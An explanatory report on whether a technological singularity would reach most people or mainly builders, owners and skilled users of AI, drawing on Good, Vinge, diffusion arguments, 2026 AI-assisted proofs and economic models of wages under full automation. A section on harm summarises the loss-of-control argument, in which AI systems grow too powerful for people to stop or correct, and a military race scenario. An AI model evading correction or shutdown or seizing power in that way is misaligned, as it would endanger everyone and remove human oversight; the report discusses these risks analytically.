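# Would a Technological Singularity Change Most People's Lives, or Only Those of a Technical Elite?

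## What a singularity is, and the ways it could reach people

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) beyond human ability drives progress so fast that earlier expectations about society no longer help predict what comes next. Mathematicians were discussing a similar idea by the 1950s, and philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers have argued about it since. They have mostly debated whether such a period will come, how soon, and whether humanity would survive it, and less about whom it would affect. It could transform daily life for nearly everyone, or its effects could stay largely with the people who build, own and skilfully use the machines, while billions of others went on living much as before.

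### The intelligence explosion

The usual starting point is an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than any human engineer and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. After the first such machine, people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often leave out that condition.

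The loop does not guarantee a runaway. Each new machine is a better designer, but it may also face a harder design problem, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. Whether ability or difficulty grows faster decides the outcome. The Oxford researcher Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge, which serves equally well for the ability of machines:

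X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

Here X is the level at time t, X′ is the speed at which it rises, g is a positive constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly the present level feeds further growth. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date. With φ = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, all the others together take only one more year. Hardly anyone thinks a real quantity would become infinite, and the formula stops describing the world at some point before that date.

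The philosopher Thorstad (2024) shows in *Against the singularity hypothesis* how much depends on the type of growth. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a faster-than-exponential model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it would take just under eighteen months. Thorstad doubts that such growth would last, because good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the old pace only because firms put in far more money and labour. This is an obstacle for Good's argument, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Sandberg points out that if people could copy minds as they copy software, extremely rapid growth would become likely, and human researchers have never multiplied like that. In any case, the question of whom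 a singularity would reach assumes that the machines exist.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the term. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned much as Good did, but added an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals, and would use part of their advantage to create still more intelligent successors.

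Vinge differed from Good on two points that bear on who is affected. He did not think a superhuman machine would remain anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, so the people who built it might have no more say over it than anyone else. He also allowed for routes to superhuman intelligence other than a thinking computer. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. If the superhuman minds are enhanced people, that raises the question of who gets the enhancement.

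### Three meanings of one word

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and finds three main groups among them. He credits this division to work by Bostrom in 1998. The first group is very fast progress, in which technology and the economy improve at an accelerating rate. The second is the arrival of superhuman minds, usually through an intelligence explosion. The third is a prediction horizon, a date beyond which people cannot foresee what the world will be like.

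Writers often treat rapid technological progress, superhuman intelligence and an unpredictable future as one idea, but any of them could occur without the others. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and Vinge interprets him as meaning ordinary progress, without superhuman intellect. A superhuman mind might exist for years without much visible progress if its ideas had to wait for slow experiments, factories and permits. A world with both rapid progress and superhuman intelligence might still be partly predictable.

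Few people hold strictly to the prediction horizon, which taken literally would make it impossible to know anything about who benefits. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998. Thirteen did, and several of them attacked the claim that the future beyond a singularity is unknowable. In his replies, Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding, but rested his case on the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics to describe a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

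The definition at the start of this section combines the three meanings in that milder form. In this report, "superhuman AI" means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. "Intelligence explosion" means only the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which is a proposed cause of a singularity but could in principle fail to produce one.

### Everyone, or a small group

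Sandberg also separates local singularities from global ones. In a local singularity, one system or a small group rapidly becomes far more capable than the rest; in a global one, the whole economy advances rapidly. This distinction concerns where progress happens, which may differ from how widely its effects spread. A single laboratory could produce something that changes every life on Earth, and an economy could boom while half the population gained nothing.

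People who expect a singularity to change everyone's life argue that medicine, farming, manufacturing, government and war all depend on intelligence, and that no one lives wholly outside them. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described such effects three years before the explosion argument. Good expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He also expected overpopulation, once disease was gone, and unemployment, once the main machines had designed efficient low-grade robots. These changes would reach even people who never use a computer. Vinge went further and wrote that the human era would end, which would affect everyone.

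The opposing position is that a singularity could be real, even spectacular, and still pass most people by. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, put it most bluntly in the 1998 discussion when he said that "most of humanity won't take part". He thought a small fraction of people might disappear over the horizon and the rest would barely be aware of it. In an economic version of this position, everybody knows about the new machines but the gains go to a few. Vinge himself supplied some material for this version. He wrote in 1993 that truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and in 1998 he imagined something like a third world spread across the whole planet, perhaps city block by city block.

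Part of the disagreement may be about time. The physicist Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, thought that Benford's claim needed more evidence, but took from it the useful point that an individual and a large group may pass through a singularity on different timescales, and that each case needs its own argument. If only the rich can buy a treatment for its first forty years and everyone has it after that, the outcome fits the narrow position at first and the broad one later. People who die in those forty years live only through the period that fits the narrow position.

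### Five routes to a person

"Reach" covers several different things, and much of the dispute becomes clearer with the routes laid out separately.

The most obvious way a singularity could reach people is through *use*. A person asks an AI system for a diagnosis, a contract or a lesson in algebra, and acts on the answer. Use depends on access, price, language, electricity and knowing what to ask.

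People can also buy or receive *goods, cures and services* that the systems make possible. A patient can take a drug without knowing that a machine designed it, just as most passengers fly without knowing how a jet engine works. Good's monthly strides in medicine are an example of this route.

*Income* can come from work or from ownership. If a singularity lets machines do a job more cheaply, the worker's pay may fall while the shareholder's dividend rises. Vinge expected "true technological unemployment", meaning a lasting loss of jobs rather than a shift of jobs between sectors.

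A singularity could also reach people through *political power*. Good supposed that the machines would offer political and economic advice, and he wanted a single machine under United Nations control because rival machines might come into conflict. For ordinary people, the concern is usually that they would lose the leverage they have because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. Vinge quoted the engineer Eric Drexler's remark about another powerful technology, that perhaps governments would simply decide they no longer needed citizens. Someone could lose political standing in this way without losing any money.

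*Harm* is the remaining route, and it can be the widest because people don't have to pay or consent to be affected. It includes accidents, weapons, crime and surveillance. The most extreme case is human extinction, which Vinge listed as a possibility but did not consider the most frightening one.

A singularity could change the life of a farmer who grows maize on two hectares, owns no smartphone and never uses AI. It could do so through the products she buys or through her income. Suppose a seed company uses AI to breed a variety that survives drought, and the dealer in the nearest town stocks it. If she can afford the seed, her harvest no longer fails in dry years. If the company prices it for large estates and she cannot afford it, the estates produce more maize, the market price drops, and her income falls.

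So we can't infer the number of changed lives from the number of users. The farmer is a non-user in both versions of the story, yet both matter more to her than a chatbot matters to an office worker who uses one to tidy up emails. A singularity could also change people's lives without improving them. One that impoverished four billion people would have transformed most lives, but not in the way its enthusiasts have in mind.

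### The technical elite, and most people

The phrase "technical elite" covers three groups whose interests can differ. *Builders* are the researchers and engineers who design and train the systems. *Owners* hold the companies, chips and data centres, either directly as founders and investors or through funds. *Skilled users* know how to get far more out of the systems than casual users do; Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. One person may belong to all three groups, like an engineer paid partly in shares. Others may belong to only one, like a retired teacher whose pension fund holds technology stocks, or a gifted student who uses the systems skilfully on a borrowed laptop.

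A singularity might treat these groups very differently. In Good's argument, machines take over the builders' own job of designing machines, and he said in 1962 that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Skill in using the systems could also lose its value if they came to understand a vague request as well as an expert one. Ownership is less exposed, since a title to a data centre stays valid however capable the equipment inside becomes, at least while courts enforce it and people control the machines. The elite after a singularity could therefore be defined much less by technical skill than by ownership. Hence the economist Patrick Francois, writing about a world where machines do every task better than humans, puts the question "Who owns the machines?" first among the challenges such a society would face.

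The world has about eight billion people, so "most people" means more than four billion. A technology could transform every life in the United States and the European Union and still reach only about one person in ten. More than three-quarters of humanity lives in Asia and Africa, so any claim about most people is chiefly a claim about them. Trying an AI system once is too little to count as "change". Both sides of the dispute mean something closer to a large and lasting difference in someone's health, income, work, safety or political standing, whichever of the five routes brings it about.

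### AI in December 2026

Some of this has already happened. As of December 2026, AI often completes software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it writes most of the code at the companies that lead its development, though it falls short of outperforming the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It has also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. More than a billion people, roughly one in eight, use AI, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released publicly.

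## Arguments about whether runaway progress could pass most people by

In a short comment that Hanson collected in 1998, Benford claimed that most people would barely notice a singularity because nothing works perfectly. Any runaway process meets what he called a "resistive term", such as equipment breaking, power failing or support not arriving. Such failures would keep interrupting the small group that was pulling away. The group would also have to obey the laws of physics, protect itself from envious neighbours, and deal with the rest of humanity whenever it wanted physical power.

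A resistive term does remove the infinity from a growth equation. In the equation for runaway growth given earlier, take φ = 2 and add a brake that tightens as X approaches a limit M:

X′(t) = g · X(t)² · (1 − X(t)/M)

X now levels off at M instead of becoming infinite at a finite date. If M is a thousand times the starting level, X still grows nearly a thousandfold, and the brake slows its growth by no more than a tenth until it reaches a hundred times that level. A society whose technology improved that much would have changed enormously, even though the curve has no mathematical singularity.

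Benford's conclusion has a further problem, because friction that slows the leaders does not protect everyone else. Nielsen also questioned the claim, because the interruptions may be temporary and the rest of humanity could follow once they end. Benford also seems to contradict himself by expecting most people to be barely aware of the fast group, yet angry enough that it would need protection from "outraged humanity". And if the group needs other people for physical power, it has to buy their electricity, land and labour or take them by force, either of which would change those people's lives.

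Vinge disagreed with Benford about this dependence. He thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not rely much on those who stayed behind. In that case, Benford's conclusion holds only if the superhumans also want nothing that ordinary people have. Vinge could imagine superhuman minds preferring the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec had sketched a future in which old-style humans kept the Earth while fierce competition went on elsewhere. Vinge added that, unfortunately, second- and third-rate superhumans might stay here. A singularity could therefore pass most people by in Benford's sense, but only if the superhumans left or lost interest, and glitches and power cuts give no reason to expect that.

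Max More, a philosopher who took part in the same discussion, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, and he accepted that faster hardware could then make it think faster than any person. But he argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money, and win the cooperation of companies and slower colleagues. He thought a handful of such minds would make little visible difference to the world, while millions working together would bring swift improvement without a sudden break.

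Economists have a formula that puts numbers on this kind of limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research, but it fits More's argument as well. Let L be the amount of thinking available, and K everything else that the work requires, such as laboratories or computing capacity. If the two count equally, output Y is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

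where ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative the inputs are complements, which means that more of one makes the other more valuable, and the scarce one becomes a bottleneck. Start with K and L both at 1, so that Y is also 1, and let L grow without limit while K stays put. The L term shrinks to nothing, and Y can never rise above 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, an endless supply of perfect thinkers makes the work go about six times faster and no more. With ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32. With ρ at zero there is no ceiling at all. Economists have estimated ρ mostly from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, so their figures are a poor guide to a world in which thinking becomes a million times more plentiful.

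More's case for little change also assumes that there will be only a few fast minds. But AI is software, so a company with one superhuman system can run as many copies as its computers allow. More was also arguing about speed, not about who benefits. He expected a superintelligence to join the existing economy and pull other processes along with it, which is nearly the opposite of Benford's picture of a group that leaves everyone else behind.

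### Why inventions arrive slowly

More pointed out that businesses used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centers on this kind of delay. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often along with changes in laws, habits and the structure of firms. A breakthrough in methods does nothing for most people until the later stages have happened, and each stage has its own speed limit.

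Safety sets one of these limits. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had been using diagnoses that doctors had already made. The need to practise in the real world is another limit. The program AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because every round of practice on real roads could hurt someone. Organisations also adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

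In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the point as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may ignore it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. AI use has grown a great deal since, so that figure is out of date, but people can still have a tool without it changing their lives.

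Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because most of the limits lie outside the AI itself. They reject the usual idea of superintelligence because they think the fair comparison is between AI and humans who have AI to help them, so they don't expect a singularity as defined here. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself in a continuing loop.

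Software engineering is their test case for 2026. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan tells Yascha Mounk that most thinking jobs have three roughly equal parts: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, which includes checking, maintaining, and taking responsibility. AI now writes most code, which shrinks the second part, but the other two have expanded to fill the time saved, and the number of employed software engineers is still growing. Mounk asks what would stop AI from taking over those parts too, perhaps in new companies organised around it from the start.

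In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) treats the whole dispute as a question of whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. People would keep a layer of work if some human ability stayed out of AI's reach, but otherwise they would have none. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that a gradual start makes AI like earlier technologies. The example of the software engineers is therefore good evidence about AI that can write code, but much weaker evidence about AI that can also decide what is worth building and be trusted to look after it.

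Technology that spreads slowly can still reach most people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and say it will not become a niche like cryptocurrency that most people can ignore. They expect its effects to be transformative but to spread over decades. If a singularity happened and its effects spread that slowly, whether most people were passed by would depend on how fast the leaders advanced in the meantime. Sandberg wrote in 1998 that differences between groups grow if technology accumulates faster than knowledge of it spreads. Suppose most people are always two years behind the leaders. If technology doubles in power every year, the leaders are always four times ahead. If it doubles every month, the same delay puts them about 17 million times ahead. The people behind still gain at the same rate as the leaders, so they might be far better off than their parents but have no say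 in what the leaders do.

### A tool for the elite

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI from inside the industry, thinks most people have so far gained very little from it. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) describes taking a few weeks off for his wedding and using AI only for searches and for creative work such as a seating chart. He found that family, food, transport and entertainment had hardly changed. He writes that the industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, cooking ware, sewing machines and indoor plumbing, whereas AI has produced few new physical goods. He calls today's AI "primarily a tool to serve the elite" and expects the average American's daily life to look much the same in fifty years.

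Lambert's elite consists of people who do knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy. This group is much larger than the one that builds or owns AI systems, but it is still a small share of humanity. He worries that a technology that leaves half of society behind will provoke a political backlash, and he compares the danger to Engels' pause, a period of British industrialisation when the economy grew but working-class wages stagnated.

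Lambert's strongest example partly undercuts his argument. He asks how a patient would come to credit OpenAI or Anthropic with saving her life if she heard about the cure from her family doctor. She probably wouldn't, but the cure would still have saved her life, and few changes are larger than that. Lambert is right that indirect benefits win companies little gratitude, which matters for politics. But a person whose kitchen and car haven't changed could still have recovered from a disease that used to kill. Going a few weeks without noticing AI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the fifty-year forecast needs other support.

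### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Lambert also asks what percentage of Americans will care that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move, in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had produced it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step of a proof. Lean specialists confirmed it within a day. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that people have solved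 hundreds of other long-standing problems with AI since September.

Two weeks later, life outside mathematics goes on as before, partly because the result is a proof. A proof is complete once a computer has checked it, so it can go from idea to finished work without involving factories, hospitals or regulators, and finishing it delivers nothing to them. Proving the Riemann hypothesis could change even less than proving most theorems, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true and had already built many other results on that assumption.

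The people immediately affected by the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis belonged to a technical elite, and they had mixed feelings about it. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard is thrilled that the problem is solved but finds it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. He notes that no human yet fully understands it.

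Such results could matter to other people through the methods used to reach them. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving one should require new mathematics or an unsuspected link between old areas. Someone would then have to find a use for the new ideas in physics, engineering or computing, and turn that use into a product. Unless AI can do that work too, it would have to go through the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

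AI's mathematical proofs could also matter as a sign of what else AI can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, takes this view in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet material for a weapon but may become so through the same process. Understanding AI describes the opposite possibility, that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding.

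The proofs show that AI can achieve something extraordinary without changing most people's lives in the following weeks. They are weaker support for Benford, since one would expect pure mathematics to affect daily life the least. A cure for a common cancer that stayed unused for ten years would be much better evidence.

### Could superhuman AI speed up its own adoption?

AI that outperformed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks could do the work of adopting new technology as well as inventing it. Arguments from slow diffusion usually assume that people and institutions set the pace of adoption, but fitting a new system to a hospital's records, training its staff and redesigning a factory are all intellectual tasks. In 1998 Vinge predicted technologies so superior and so easy to install that owners would have to adopt them, even if they had huge investments in older ones. Firms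 that refused to change would face competitors built around AI. Prices might also fall, which is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's main reason for expecting advanced technology to reach everyone.

A Forethought note makes a version of this argument for AI research. Over time, people reorganise their work to use whatever has become plentiful, which formulas with a fixed bottleneck leave out. This takes humans years, but very fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. Better algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same computers, so the scarce input would grow too. The note gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI software could improve by the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year, without more hardware. The note describes these numbers as very tentative. They also concern AI research, where nearly all the work happens inside computers, unlike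 farming or construction.

How soon physical changes reach most people depends largely on robots. Max More said in 1998 that physical change would take time unless advanced robotics or nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. If robots can build factories, and those factories can build more robots, the supply of equipment is no longer fixed. If there are at first enough machines to serve one person in a thousand, ten doublings are enough to serve everyone. That takes fifty years if the number of machines doubles every five years, and two and a half years if it doubles every three months. The doubling time depends on how quickly mines, power stations and chip plants can supply the factories, and none of the arguments here settles that.

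Some delays come mainly from rules and the need for agreement, rather than from a lack of intelligence or equipment. A superhuman system could design a drug trial in a minute, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years unless regulators came to trust a simulation instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits should exist because societies have good reasons not to allow rapid experiments on people. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear to everyone. More intelligence would not obviously fix that, because the obstacle is getting many parties to agree.

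The self-acceleration argument is therefore most convincing where people want to buy the product and face few legal barriers. It is much weaker for people who can't afford the product, because they would still have to pay for it, however quickly it could be sold. Their first experience of the new machines might be competing with them for work.

### Why a system in isolation might stay narrow

People who fear or hope for a sudden intelligence explosion often picture it inside data centres, where automated researchers improve AI in private and then surprise the world. That would be a modern form of Benford's fast group. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this won't happen, because AI becomes good at what it gets to practise. Code is unusually easy to practise because the text of a program is the program itself, whereas the text available for most jobs only describes the work.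 For example, a system can read many books about negotiation without having a record of which moves succeed.

Reed doesn't think that learning more from less data solves this, because for many tasks the data doesn't exist. He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either, because a simulator would need to know what customers and voters want, and they reveal that only by choosing, a point he connects with the economist Friedrich Hayek. A system cut off from those people would improve its test scores instead of its real ability. His title refers to this problem through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In one widely used coding test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the answers that automatic graders accept.

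If Reed is right, superhuman AI can arrive only after long and expensive practice throughout the economy, so it could not appear among a few people without everyone else noticing. But a technology can affect people without benefiting them. A company might pay workers to record what they do, train a system on the recordings, and then sell it to their employer to replace them. Reed also suggests that AI companies may take over industries one at a time and run every part of them. In that case the effects could reach millions of workers and customers while very few people owned the companies.

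The mathematical proofs fit his account, because Lean can check a proof without help from the outside world. Yudkowsky agrees that definite tests are what count, but they disagree about how far such tests can take AI. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from two early case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That supports Reed for now, although the field can change a lot in three months.

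### Harm that nobody could opt out of

Yudkowsky said in the 1998 discussion that a singularity happens to everyone, a prospect he then welcomed. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title also implies that everyone would be affected.

According to the argument for loss of control, AI systems gain more power over the world as they become more capable, until people can no longer stop or correct them. If the systems' goals conflict with human survival, the people who built them, the company's shareholders and people who live far from any computer would all be in danger.

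Even the greatest benefits of runaway progress could stay with a few people, whereas nobody could confine a global catastrophe to the people who caused it. A company can withhold a treatment from patients who don't pay, and a government can keep a powerful system for its own citizens. The contrast is less sharp for smaller effects. Some benefits, like the eradication of a disease, are hard to restrict, and many harms, like surveillance or the loss of a job, fall mainly on people with little money or power.

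This shows how many people a catastrophe would affect, but not how likely one is. Even a 1% chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Humans could also lose control without going extinct. In Moravec's scenario, they keep the Earth but have no say beyond it, so daily life might continue much as before under rulers that people could not remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument's step from capability to power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they think people can decide how much it is allowed to do. Engineers can already give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, and build in automatic shut-offs. Companies also have commercial reasons to use these safeguards. Uber and Cruise, which had poorer safety records with self-driving cars than Waymo,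 both dropped out of the market. They admit that this is little comfort if a careless company is so large that its failure could bring down civilisation, which is why they want power spread more widely.

The analysis excludes military AI because much of it is secret and its dynamics differ. Yet the extinction scenario that Vinge described in 1998 was military. In it, two states are each building a superhuman intellect, convinced that the first to succeed will win the final victory. They spy on each other with ever better technology, and in the last hours both take enormous risks. Commercial pressure would do little to restrain either state, and people in every other country would share the consequences.

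## Economic models of who earns what when machines can do all work

Suppose that people avoid a catastrophe, and that machines can do every job and do what their owners want. In economic models of such a world, a few owners could become immensely rich and receive nearly all income. Most people live mainly on wages, but they would not necessarily become poor. An ordinary worker could still earn more than before, even with a tiny share of all income, if the total grew enough.

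### When compute can replace any worker

The cleanest of these models comes from Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the amount of compute, or computing capacity, that AI would need to match one person at each kind of work. For many jobs today, no amount is enough. AGI arrives when a finite amount is enough for every job. That amount can still be large, so people may keep the jobs that would use up a vast amount of compute.

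Restrepo includes physical work by assuming that computers can control machines, and by counting the energy they use as part of compute. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch. Even if a therapist's warmth can't be copied, he asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. His other main assumption is that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

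He then divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. He gives producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order as likely examples. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

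In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. This seems to break the principle of comparative advantage, by which two trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively best, since that principle suggests leaving some bottleneck work entirely to people. But the number of people stays fixed while compute keeps growing. Any bottleneck left to people alone would hold back everything else, and its price would rise until using compute for it became profitable.

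An imaginary economy with 100 workers shows the effect on pay. Its output is the square root of the product of the amount of calculation and the amount of repair. A worker can do one unit of either. One unit of compute can do one unit of calculation, and after AGI arrives, four units can do one unit of repair.

| Machines | Output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
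| 10,000 units of compute, able only to calculate | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 10,000 units, able to calculate and repair | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 units, able to calculate and repair | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

With no computers, the workers split evenly between the two tasks and earn 0.5 each. When computers take over calculation, all the workers move to repair, and abundant calculation makes each repair much more valuable, so the wage rises tenfold to 5. Once computers can also do repairs, output more than doubles, but the wage drops to 1 because an employer can replace a worker with four units of compute, which are worth 1. A hundred times more compute then makes the economy almost a hundred times larger, but the wage stays at 1.

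In symbols, output used to be a product, √(Q × L), where Q is compute and L is the number of workers. After AGI it is a sum, (Q + 4L)/4. Restrepo proves that the same change happens whichever formula the economy starts with, as long as doubling every input doubles output. When all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute and H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human work. Extra compute no longer makes workers more valuable, because it no longer needs them. Nor does their pay fall to nothing, since each person still saves an employer some costly compute. If some supplementary work stays with people, it adds a term that doesn't grow with Q. It offers no escape from the ceiling on pay: if waiters cost more than the compute that could replace them, restaurants would buy the compute.

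### Higher wages, vanishing share

Labour's share of income can be no larger than H/(Q + H), where H is the combined computing power of human brains and Q is that of the world's computers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, H is 8 × 10^25 for eight billion people. If the world's computers perform 10^26 operations per second, workers get at most 44% of income. If they perform 10^30, workers get at most 0.008%, or about 0.8% using the higher estimate for the brain.

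Restrepo puts present capacity at about 10^21, based on an estimate for early 2023. Compute would have to double about 17 times to reach 10^26 and another 13 times to reach 10^30. The formula doesn't apply to workers' share today, because AI can't yet do all the work. H measures the compute that AI needs to do a person's job, and the brain's compute is only a stand-in for that amount. If better algorithms halved the amount for every job, labour's maximum share would fall, but wages would not, because each unit of compute would also produce twice as much.

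Restrepo also considers the case where machines do science, so that technology improves as compute grows. He finds that growth can be very fast but not infinite, because it still depends on how fast people build computers. Let β (beta) measure how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If compute grows at rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. His equations imply that wages rise with technology. If β is 3 and compute grows by 50% a year, output grows by about 67% a year and wages by about 17%. A nurse's or driver's pay would then double roughly every four years, even as workers' combined share of the world's income fell towards zero.

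That outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below their level in an economy with no compute. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they would in that economy, so if the outside economy is competitive and efficient, it must pay them at least that much. In the imaginary economy, the final wage of 1 is twice what workers earned without computers, but a fifth of what they earned when computers could only calculate.

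Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, think it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo also shows that if compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and pay changes smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when a machine learns the last task that only people in that trade could do.

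The commentary also questions the assumption that only compute and human skill are scarce, since rare minerals could limit growth whatever machines can do. Restrepo concedes that his zone without AI would then have to compete with everyone else for land and materials. He replies that AI would help to expand their supply, and that wages and land rents together would still rise, since people own land just as they own their labour. Higher land rents would benefit landowners, but a tenant whose landlord could rent the site to a data centre might be worse off.

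Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018, although gains in AI chips have lasted longer. They cite an estimate that for many visual tasks computers could already do, hiring people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If they are right, the economy could spend a long time in the stage when machines do part of the work and people are still essential for the rest, which may be the best stage for workers. Their most troubling objection, a political one, is that the owners of AI companies could become so powerful that pay no longer reflected what people produce, in which case none of Restrepo's results about wages would hold.

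### Who owns the capital

If nearly all income goes to compute, most people's economic position depends on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless something like a war interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

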